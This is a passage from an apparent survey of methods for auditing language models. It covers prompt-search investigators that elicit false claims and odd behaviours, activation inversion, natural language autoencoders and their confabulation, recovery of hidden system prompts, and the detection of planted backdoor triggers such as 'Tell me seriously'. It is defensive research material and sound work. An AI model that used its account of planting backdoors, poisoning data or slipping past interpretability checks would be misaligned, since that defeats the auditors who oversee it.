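Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators, each with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written. The reward for a prompt becomes

log p(y|x) − λ log q̄(x|y)

where q̄ is the average of the earlier investigators and λ = β₁ − β₂. After the first round has learned to repeat, repetition is expensive, and the next round has to find something else. One later prompt for the same target was "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", which the target phrase completes naturally. The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method of optimisation that improves a mixture by adding one component at a time.

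For a passage about the red panda, the first round mostly repeated the passage. The second put facts about the animal's size and weight first, as in a reference table, and the third led up to the passage with an invented news item. On 4,096 test passages, combining four rounds gave both more variety and better prompts:

| Investigator | Average score | Score of best prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
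| Supervised learning only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After preference optimisation | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

The scores are log-probabilities of the target, so a score closer to zero is better. Preference optimisation cut the entropy by more than half, and the later rounds raised it above its original level.

### Eliciting false claims and odd personalities

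An auditor is usually interested in a kind of behaviour rather than an exact string. Li and colleagues describe the behaviour with a rubric, which consists of a question about the response and the desired answer. One model writes a response that satisfies the rubric, and an investigator then writes a prompt meant to elicit that response.

They applied this to 3,600 false claims from a collection of common misconceptions, with Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct as the target. One claim is that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. For this claim, the investigator generated an indirect question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target's output was that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge.

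With 25 prompts per claim, the full method elicited 85.2% of the false claims. A second test used 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric manual, such as repeating actions to suppress unwanted thoughts, and the method elicited 80.7% of these behaviours. A behaviour counted as elicited if any of the 25 prompts worked, so these figures do not show how often the model behaves this way in ordinary use.

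Most of the success came from the first stage of training. Investigators trained only with supervised learning reached 81.7% and 75.5%. The later stages added only a few percentage points, although pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the rate for false claims to 93%.

Some of the successes are also debatable. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. The model responded by describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. Most readers would call this playing along with a story, not a factual error. A language model judged the responses, and Li and colleagues warn that investigators can learn to exploit such judges. Jones and colleagues had encountered the same problem when ARCA found non-toxic text that a toxicity classifier labelled as toxic.

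### From prompts to patterns

Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several members of Li's team worked, extended this approach in 2025. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a described behaviour from larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3. When a behaviour is very rare, nearly every prompt fails and the agent gets no feedback. Transluce therefore guided the search with a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit the description. The agents found ordinary-looking prompts that elicited previously unknown harmful behaviours.

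*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about the ethics of throwing someone off an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns and ran each model repeatedly to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in 1% of responses and others in nearly all.

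Chowdhury and colleagues know which prompts lead to the behaviours and how reliably, but they write that they can't explain why the model switches to Russian. They suggest testing which parts of the prompt matter, looking for causes in the training data, or using interpretability tools. The successful prompts are a starting point for those tests. To explain why the model answered in Russian rather than English, an investigator would also need similar prompts that lead to English.

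In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of prompts, described in plain language, instead of individual prompts. One category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model writes categories and another writes realistic queries within them. Both were trained on real conversations. A third model scores the target model's responses to these queries, and the category's score combines the scores of its queries. A filter penalises queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

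In one of Rahn and colleagues' search methods, a language model identifies what the most successful queries so far have in common, and that becomes the new category. The search then tries related categories that drop some of the attributes. Across seven models, they found surprising combinations of attributes. For example, a question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce the claim that AI will rule humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a list in chronological order.

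This is a better explanation than a list of prompts by most of the five criteria. It is short, it predicts the response to new queries in the category, and anyone can test it by changing the language or the format. But it may not describe where most of the bad responses come from, because the search looks for categories with high failure rates. Suppose one query in a million belongs to a category where half the queries fail, and one query in a hundred belongs to a category where one in a thousand fails. The second category causes 20 times as many failures, but a search for the highest rate would return the first.

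*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) is closer to the posterior in this respect. Its method estimates how often severe behaviours occur, but it also samples prompts conditional on a behaviour having occurred and shows how those prompts change as the severity threshold rises.

### How close these methods come to the posterior

The choice of prior affects what these methods find. Li and colleagues replaced the real conversations in the investigator's first stage of training with synthetic ones, then tested its prompts on other models using 50 requests that a model should refuse. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompts worked for 26% of the requests when the investigator had trained on real conversations, and for none when it had trained on synthetic ones. The real conversations may have included attacks written by people, which the investigator could imitate.

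Neither collection necessarily resembles the prompts a given chatbot receives. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, argues that auditors also need to know how likely the situations that elicit a behaviour are in real use. Auditors without access to user data can simulate users, but their results then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

Coverage is a harder problem. If an investigator reproduces part of the posterior perfectly and misses the rest, the divergence in Li and colleagues' objective is −log c, where c is the total probability of the part it covers. Missing half of the posterior therefore gives a divergence of only 0.69, and missing a tenth gives 0.11. Writing prompts that are extremely improbable under the posterior can increase the divergence far more, so the objective discourages bad prompts much more strongly than omissions.

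The investigator cannot detect the omission from the value of the objective either. That value equals log p(y) minus the divergence, and nobody knows log p(y), because computing it would require summing over all prompts. A low value might mean that the investigator has missed something or that the output is rare.

Entropy measures the variety of the prompts that an investigator writes. It can be high even if they all belong to one family, so high entropy does not show that the search has found other families. Li and colleagues' gains became small after about four rounds, which shows only that their procedure had stopped finding much that was new.

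For common outputs, an auditor can run a partial test by drawing a prompt from the prior, running the model on it, and checking whether the investigator, given only the output, assigns a reasonable probability to prompts of that kind. Because the prompt produced the output, it is a fair sample from the posterior. Over many such pairs, a family of prompts that the investigator has missed should show up. Li and colleagues had such pairs for their web passages, but they scored the investigators on how well their prompts worked and how varied those prompts were, not on whether they covered the original prompts.

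The test fails for the rare behaviours that auditors worry about most. If one ordinary prompt in a hundred million leads to a behaviour, drawing prompts at random will almost never produce an example to check. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that finding no failure does not guarantee that there is none, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some deliberately planted backdoors no efficient search can succeed. Comparing the results of several different searches helps somewhat, but searches that start from similar language models are likely to miss the same prompts.

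## Inverting internal activations

A search that starts from an output can find prompts that produce it in unrelated ways. Inversion can also start from an activation inside the model and look for inputs that lead to it. This should distinguish prompts that work differently, at least at the layers where the model processes them differently. It also makes inversion a tool of mechanistic interpretability, because the inputs are evidence about what the model has computed by that point.

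Exact inversion would just return the whole prompt, so researchers collect many inputs with similar activations and look for what the inputs have in common.

### InversionView

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) treats the information in an activation as whatever is shared by the inputs in its ε-preimage, the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation. If one part of a model computes nearly the same vector for "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", but a clearly different one whenever the subject is someone else, then that vector encodes that the subject is John and nothing about leave or dogs.

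In their main examples, they measure distance relative to the length of the activation under study, z_q:

D(z, z_q) = ‖z − z_q‖ / ‖z_q‖

They set ε to 0.1, so an input belongs to the ε-preimage if its activation z differs from z_q by at most a tenth of z_q's length. They chose this value after trying several because it gave sets of inputs with a clear common concept. A different ε could make the same activation appear to encode more or less information.

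There are too many inputs to test them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, the decoder, to propose candidates. They run the original model on many inputs, store the activations, and train the decoder to write each input from its activation. Given a new activation, the decoder writes a batch of possible inputs. To make the batch more varied, they add noise to the activation and use extra randomness. They then run every candidate through the original model and measure how far its activation is from z_q.

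This last step keeps a bad guess from doing harm. But it cannot reveal inputs that the decoder never proposes, and a missing group of inputs would make the activation seem to encode more than it does. In one case study, Huang and colleagues looked for such gaps by enumerating inputs. They also wrote counterexamples to their interpretations by hand, and these always fell outside the ε-preimage.

### Following a count through a network

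Their clearest example is a two-layer network that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because the letter after the bar, v, appears eight times before it. The network was right on 99.5% of test inputs. When Huang and colleagues inverted its activations for an input with three g's, they found the following:

| Where the activation comes from | Letter counted in similar inputs | Count in similar inputs |
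|---|---|---|
| The "g" after the bar, midway through layer 1 | g | 3, but some with 4 are also close |
| The "g" after the bar, end of layer 1 | g | 3 |
| The colon, layer 2 | c, m and others | 3 |

In the first layer, an attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, gathers information from the earlier g's. At this point the activation encodes the letter clearly but the count only roughly. The rest of the layer makes the count more precise. In the second layer, another attention head copies the result to the colon, where the network produces its answer. Three c's or three m's now give almost the same activation as three g's, because the activation still encodes the count but has mostly lost the letter's identity, which the network no longer needs.

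Inverting the answer "3" would have produced the same mixture of letters, but it would not have shown that the network still encoded the letter one layer earlier.

The ε-preimages show that the count is present, but not that the network uses it. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and seeing how the output changes. They changed one letter before the bar, which changed the count, and copied activations from the run on this altered input into the run on the original. Copying either the first attention head's output at the letter after the bar or the second head's output at the colon accounted for the whole change in the answer. After they copied one, copying the other had almost no further effect, as expected if the count passes through the two heads in sequence.

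The method also explained the errors of a small network that adds three-digit numbers. To get the first digit of the answer, the network combined the hundreds digits with the carry from the tens, but it did not reliably take account of a carry from the ones. In 345 + 456, for example, the tens digits add to 9, and the carry from the ones makes 10, so the first digit should be 8 instead of 7. Huang and colleagues found that this flaw accounted for all the network's mistakes. Testing every possible sum would have revealed the same pattern of errors, but not where in the network the carry was lost.

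*InversionView* also tests its method on GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had worked out the roles of 26 attention heads in one task using experiments designed for each. The method gave a different interpretation for only three of them. The largest model in the paper had 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper examines only a few of that model's attention heads. The method requires training a decoder on suitable inputs and then reading the samples for each activation, which takes a lot of work in a large model. *InverseScope* (2025) is a later method of the same kind.

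### Writing text for any direction

InversionView starts from an activation that the model computed for some input. But researchers often want to interpret a direction in the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. They might have found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into combinations of learned directions called features. They usually search a large collection of text for the passages that activate the direction most strongly, but this can only find passages that are in the collection.

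De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a language model to write the passages instead. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel, or MAEM. It starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives a direction v. The score for the text x that it writes is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

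where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t and cos is the cosine similarity. A text scores well if any one of its tokens produces an activation that points along v.

The MAEM first trains on directions paired with texts known to activate them. It then trains with reinforcement learning, in which it writes texts, the original model processes them, and high-scoring texts become more likely. InversionView's decoder learns to reproduce one particular input, whereas a MAEM can write any text that produces the right activation. Anyone with the original model can check the result by running the text through it.

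De Schamphelaere and colleagues first tested the MAEM on activations from passages it had not seen. They subtracted the average activation from every vector, because activations share a large component that would otherwise inflate the scores. With one attempt per activation, the MAEM's texts had an average similarity of 0.80 to the target, and the best of 64 attempts averaged 0.87. The best passage in a 10-million-token corpus averaged 0.60. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, produced text that scored between 0.64 and 0.74 and was much less fluent. The MAEM's texts were slightly more probable than the original passages according to a separate language model, so training had not made it produce the gibberish that prompt searches often return.

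The MAEM was trained only on English text, but it beat corpus search on 12 of 21 other kinds of text (natural languages, programming languages and mathematical sources), even when the search used text of the same kind.

The MAEM also did well on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For each of 334 concepts, De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed the direction as the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. The MAEM wrote eight texts from each direction, and GPT-5.6 Sol used them to pick the right concept from ten descriptions 95.8% of the time. With the autoencoder's descriptions it was right 92.8% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference, and with corpus passages 61.4%. Picking from a list of ten is easier than naming a concept unaided,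 but GPT-5.6 Sol was right only 19.5% of the time with texts from an untrained copy of the model.

Some of the MAEM's texts mention things that the prompt only implies. One prompt describes a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" and which appears on a state flag. From the activation at the last token, the MAEM wrote about a brown bear on a state flag, which suggests that the model had already solved the riddle. At least one of the MAEM's eight texts named the unstated link for half of 92 similar prompts, compared with 81.5% for the autoencoder. But a MAEM is itself a capable language model, so it might have solved the riddle from an activation that encoded only the clues. Replacing "bear" with another animal and comparing the scores would help distinguish these possibilities.

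### Recovering triggers from a backdoor's weights

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also built 48 backdoors. Each was a small adjustment to the model's weights that made it respond to a trigger with a payload, a short list of related words. One of them responded to mentions of Norway with "rage, hate, destroy". The adjustments were rank-1 LoRAs, which have a particularly simple structure. Roughly speaking, each changes an activation h into

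h + (a · h) b

The read direction a determines what the backdoor responds to, and the write direction b determines what it adds. Inverting a should therefore produce text about the trigger, and inverting b should produce text about the payload.

For the 32 backdoors with a thematic trigger, such as Norway or violins, 69% of the MAEM's texts from the read direction named the trigger. For the 16 triggered by a three-digit code, none did. The code backdoors responded to 95.3% of test prompts containing the right code and 0.1% of those containing other codes, so the model could recognise codes that the MAEM could not write. Corpus search found thematic triggers less often (49%) but did slightly better on codes (5%).

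The 69% figure also assumes that the investigator knows the sign of the read direction. The formula stays the same if a and b both change sign, so the investigator cannot tell from the weights whether a or −a corresponds to the trigger. Of the texts from both directions, 35% named a thematic trigger. That would probably still be enough, since an investigator who saw Norway in a third of the texts would have good reason to test it.

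Payloads were easier to recover. With the write direction, 85% of the MAEM's texts contained a payload word for the thematic backdoors and 21% for the numeric ones. Corpus search rarely succeeded. These results all depend on having the backdoor's weights separately from the rest of the model. An auditor who suspects that someone trained a backdoor into the whole model first has to find a direction to invert.

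### Features without examples, and examples that are too narrow

The MAEM failed on some directions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder, and for about 11% of them, none of eight texts activated the feature. With 64 texts, this fell to 6.5%. Rare features and features that depend on position or layout were harder. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but on only 0.1% of those related to topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a single direction may not contain enough information about the context in which these features are active. If so, other methods that read one direction at a time should have trouble with the same features.

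When the MAEM succeeded, its texts were often too similar to each other. In another test, one language model described each feature from example texts, and a second used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. With descriptions based on the MAEM's texts, the second model identified 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% with descriptions based on corpus passages. It also produced fewer false alarms with the MAEM-based descriptions, so they were specific but too narrow.

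The reward at least partly explains this. For example, a feature might respond to all dogs but most strongly to puppies. A MAEM would get the highest reward by writing about puppies every time, so a description based on its texts would not cover an article about greyhounds. Choosing the most varied of the MAEM's texts did not close the gap.

### When the strongest example misleads

Image models have a more serious version of this problem. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and adjusts it until it activates a chosen unit of a network as strongly as possible. The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network whose visualisations were unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

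Geirhos and colleagues started with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation. They then added a new unit that copies the feather unit when the classifier detects a photograph and the donut unit when it does not. On photographs, the new unit responds to feathers and not to donuts, but visualising it produces an image of a donut. They did this for every unit in the network's last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

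Few networks contain such a trick, so the researchers also examined an ordinary one. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The network reached the same answer through largely different processing, much as language models often process machine-generated prompts differently from natural text.

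A unit's strongest and weakest images also do not determine how it responds to other images. Two units could share the same strongest image, with activation 1, and the same weakest image, with activation 0, yet have activations of 0.9 and 0.1 on a new photograph. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the extremes guarantees a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. Such a guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight-line function of a single input.

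The same objection applies to MAEMs, because they also search for the strongest response. Their fluent texts may be closer to ordinary input than synthetic images are, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues accept that a high score does not guarantee a correct interpretation. The objection applies less to InversionView, which searches for inputs whose activations are close to one that actually occurred and shows which similar inputs fall outside the ε-preimage. Researchers have also tested directly whether visualisations help people predict a network's responses.

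### Describing an activation in words

A reader given examples has to work out what they have in common. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

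‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success on a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the words' ordinary meaning.

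The descriptions can identify something that affects the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model had written the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

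But NLAs also confabulate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA described it as referring to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

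*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported by the source text or directly contradicted it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The judge compared each claim only with the text, so it might also have counted correct claims about what the model expected to come next as unsupported.

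Even so, the descriptions alone contained enough information for a language model to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The evidence on whether training makes confabulation worse is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

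### Identifying an activation without describing it

A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but it may be enough for the reconstructor to infer that the text is about somebody's real name. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is accurate.

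Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released NLA, using its reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not clearly better than chance. The test also treated the NLA's original descriptions as true, although they may have contained false claims.

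Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the training objective. If activations are scaled to length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that the description fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

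An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation to remove the noise from. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right", so including that word earns a reward. On Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions stayed about as informative. The improvement was smaller on the other two models. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted on all three, and the new objective does not directly reward truth.

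### Does a description add anything to the input?

Even an accurate description may only repeat what was in the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used two earlier methods to examine this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's processing and prompts the model to describe the activation's content. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Information is "privileged" here if it comes from the target model's internal state and is not available from its input.

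In one experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained an inverter to reconstruct the text from a layer's activations. They then gave the reconstructed text, but not the activations, to an ordinary language model and asked it the same questions they asked LIT. The questions were about facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text.

| Question | LIT, from activations | Ordinary model, from inverted text |
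|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 78% | 82% |
| Country a food comes from | 30% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 68% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 83% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 66% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 42% | 42% |

Inversion followed by ordinary question answering did at least as well as LIT on four of the six, so LIT's answers to such questions are not evidence that it extracts information stored in the target model. LIT may recover only the country's name and supply the currency from its own training.

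To separate the two models' knowledge, they trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that does not exist. The target model learned these facts, but neither Patchscopes nor LIT extracted any of them from its activations. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that only the model writing the answers had learned about the people. That model gave the favourite food listed in the biography 38% of the time with Patchscopes and 45% with LIT, although the activations came from a model that had not learned about these people. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these would have been lucky guesses, but the rest must have come from the answering model's own knowledge.

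The experiments did not include NLAs. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so the two share most of their knowledge, which makes it even harder to tell which model's knowledge a description reflects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not encode.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes inversion an explicit part of its method. Its system, AVPO, first uses an inverter to turn an activation into text, without access to any question. A separate model then answers questions from that text alone, so an investigator can read what each answer is based on. Training rewards the inverter for preserving the gist, details, names and numbers of the original.

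On one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, three methods that answer questions directly from activations invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO. AVPO usually left the name out and gave the correct one only 3% of the time, while the best of the other methods did so 9% of the time. Training with rewards also reduced the system's accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as a model that answered with no information about the patient.

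For an auditor who already has the transcript, a description is useful if it improves predictions of what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this by giving a language model a transcript and a claim about how the target model would behave if the transcript were different, then asking it to estimate the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions, the language model can also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). According to *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), such tools provided no insight beyond the target model's written reasoning, although Anthropic has found NLAs useful for suggesting hypotheses during audits.

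## Experiments with a planted cause

Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary model behaves as it does, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. Researchers can create one by giving a model a secret prompt or training it to respond to a trigger. They then test whether a method can find the cause they planted.

In reconstruction experiments, researchers know which text the model received but not which part of it led to the output. When they plant a cause, they know both, because they can check that the model behaves differently without it. They can also tell when a search ends with a plausible but wrong answer, which an auditor would probably miss.

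### Recovering a hidden prompt from numbers

A model can pass on a preference to another model through seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. A teacher model receives a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." It then continues lists of random-looking numbers. Given 796, 689 and 494, for example, it might add 873, 762 and 654. When researchers train a student model on thousands of these continuations, the student may start to name the cat as its favourite animal.

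Hu and colleagues turned this into a test of inversion. Their method, SALVE, takes 10,000 number lists and the model that wrote them, and tries to find the teacher's system prompt. Their theorem implies that the true prompt has the lowest expected loss (the average of −log p(y|x, s)), so SALVE searches for the prompt with the lowest loss on these lists.

SALVE first optimises a soft prompt, a series of 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any real tokens, so SALVE can adjust them by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The resulting soft prompt fits the data, but nobody can read it.

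SALVE then gets the model to put the soft prompt into words. It places the vectors where the system prompt would go and instructs the model to reply with only its system prompt. This often fails, and the model instead returns a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the request.

To make this step more reliable, SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time with a beam search. In each round, it takes the four best partial descriptions and samples 16 next sentences for each. It tries all 64 results as ordinary system prompts, measures their loss on 256 number lists, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. After 12 rounds, it returns the text that had the lowest loss at any stage. The search can work sentence by sentence because the loss of a description's opening generally predicts the loss of the whole.

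Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each of four animals, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared it with several other methods. GCG uses gradients to swap tokens, and GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens. In OPRO, another language model reads some of the data and suggests prompts. LARGO, an earlier method, also puts soft prompts into words.

| System prompt | Loss on new number lists | Runs that named the animal | Model gives the animal as its favourite |
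|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's actual prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

One of SALVE's prompts for the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Anyone who read it would know what the researchers had planted, though it didn't match exactly. The beam search made little difference here, since choosing the best of many complete descriptions also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. In harder tests, the beam search found more interpretable prompts.

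### A good fit without the cause

GCG's prompts fitted the numbers much better than no prompt, closing 47% of the gap to the teacher's actual prompt, compared with 76% for SALVE. But none of GCG's prompts named the animal, and one for the cat data included the words "fungal NK Willow school".

GCG's prompts probably did not capture the preference in a form that people can't read, as an evil twin captures an ordinary request. The last column of the table shows that, with these prompts in place, the model named the planted animal as its favourite 7% of the time, hardly more than the 4% with no prompt. The prompts helped to predict new lists of numbers, but not the model's answers about animals.

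GBDA and LARGO had almost the same loss, but LARGO's inputs named the animal in seven runs and GBDA's in none. A lower loss therefore doesn't by itself make an input a better explanation. An investigator who didn't know the true prompt also couldn't tell how far each search had fallen short, because she wouldn't know that a loss of 0.410 was possible.

Readable prompts were not necessarily better. OPRO produced a prompt for "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which sounds reasonable, but its prompts fitted worse than no prompt. A version of GCG that favoured fluent text reached a loss of 0.517, and its prompts never included the animal's name either.

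### When no prompt produced the data

SALVE was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by adding a steering vector to its activations instead of using a prompt. In roughly a third of these runs, the beam search found a description that named the animal but did not select it. Hu and colleagues think a more generic prompt sometimes fits the numbers better. If so, the best-fitting text was further from the cause than one that fitted less well. The theorem doesn't apply here because no prompt produced the data, and a single prompt may not capture everything a change inside the model can do.

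Another experiment tested SALVE on preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better. It used the 25,000 pairs, out of 740,000 existing ones, that agreed most with a secret prompt, such as an instruction to be evil. SALVE often recovered the trait in the secret prompt. For example, one prompt it produced told the model to imagine being "a malevolent AI". On randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost always produced generic prompts.

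One prompt that SALVE recovered from data selected for flattery contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues could dismiss the line about carbs as confabulation because they knew what they had planted. An auditor who recovered the same prompt from real training data would have to test both parts of it.

A cause can also be present in the data without affecting a model trained on them. Training hardly changed the favourite animal of students based on Llama 3, but SALVE still recovered the planted preference from the numbers they were trained on. The preference did appear when Hu and colleagues changed the training, for instance by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. SALVE's description explained well where the numbers came from, but it would have poorly predicted how the original students behaved.

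### Searching for a trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually has neither the logits SODA used nor the separate backdoor weights the MAEM used. The backdoors in the following experiments come from poisoned training data, so they lack the cryptographic protection of those Goldwasser and colleagues described.

The search for triggers began with image classifiers, and Neural Cleanse (2019) is an early example. According to *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), such methods assume a way of adding the trigger to an image, such as pasting on a patch. For each class, they then search for a trigger that makes the classifier assign images to that class, and they flag a class if its result is an outlier.

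Text is harder to search. Even the roughly 58,000 English tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ three-token triggers.

Ordinary causes can also hide a planted one. In one test, the researchers trained a small model to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it label negative reviews as positive. They then ranked single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. The ranking was correct, since words of praise do make a review look more positive, but it did not help find the planted cause.

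*CSO-LLM* therefore penalises tokens that work in the same way as praise. Each candidate z gets the score

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where a lower score is better. M(z) is the average probability of the original class minus that of the target class after z is added. C(z) measures how closely the change that z causes in the model's activations matches the difference between negative and positive reviews. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8, which moves "seriously" up to second place. The search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token to them in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score stops improving much.

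The researchers then planted the same trigger in versions of Qwen3-4B that sorted questions into seven topics. They used ten models and a three-token trigger, so the search had 30 tokens to find. It found all 30 when the poisoned training examples had false labels, and 25 when their labels were correct. Without the penalty, it found 8 and 5, respectively. The method is slow, taking about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it works only on models that choose from a fixed set of answers.

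The penalty depends on the model's activations. "Effective" was the better candidate based on outputs alone, so the search could separate the planted cause from the ordinary ones only with information about how a token worked.

### Triggers in memorised text

A chatbot can write anything, so there is no short list of classes to check. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of the search by getting the model to output some of its training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no training data, no clean copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger. It assumes that the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples, that the trigger is a fixed string, and that the model has memorised some of the examples.

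The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and samples continuations with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these continuations and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
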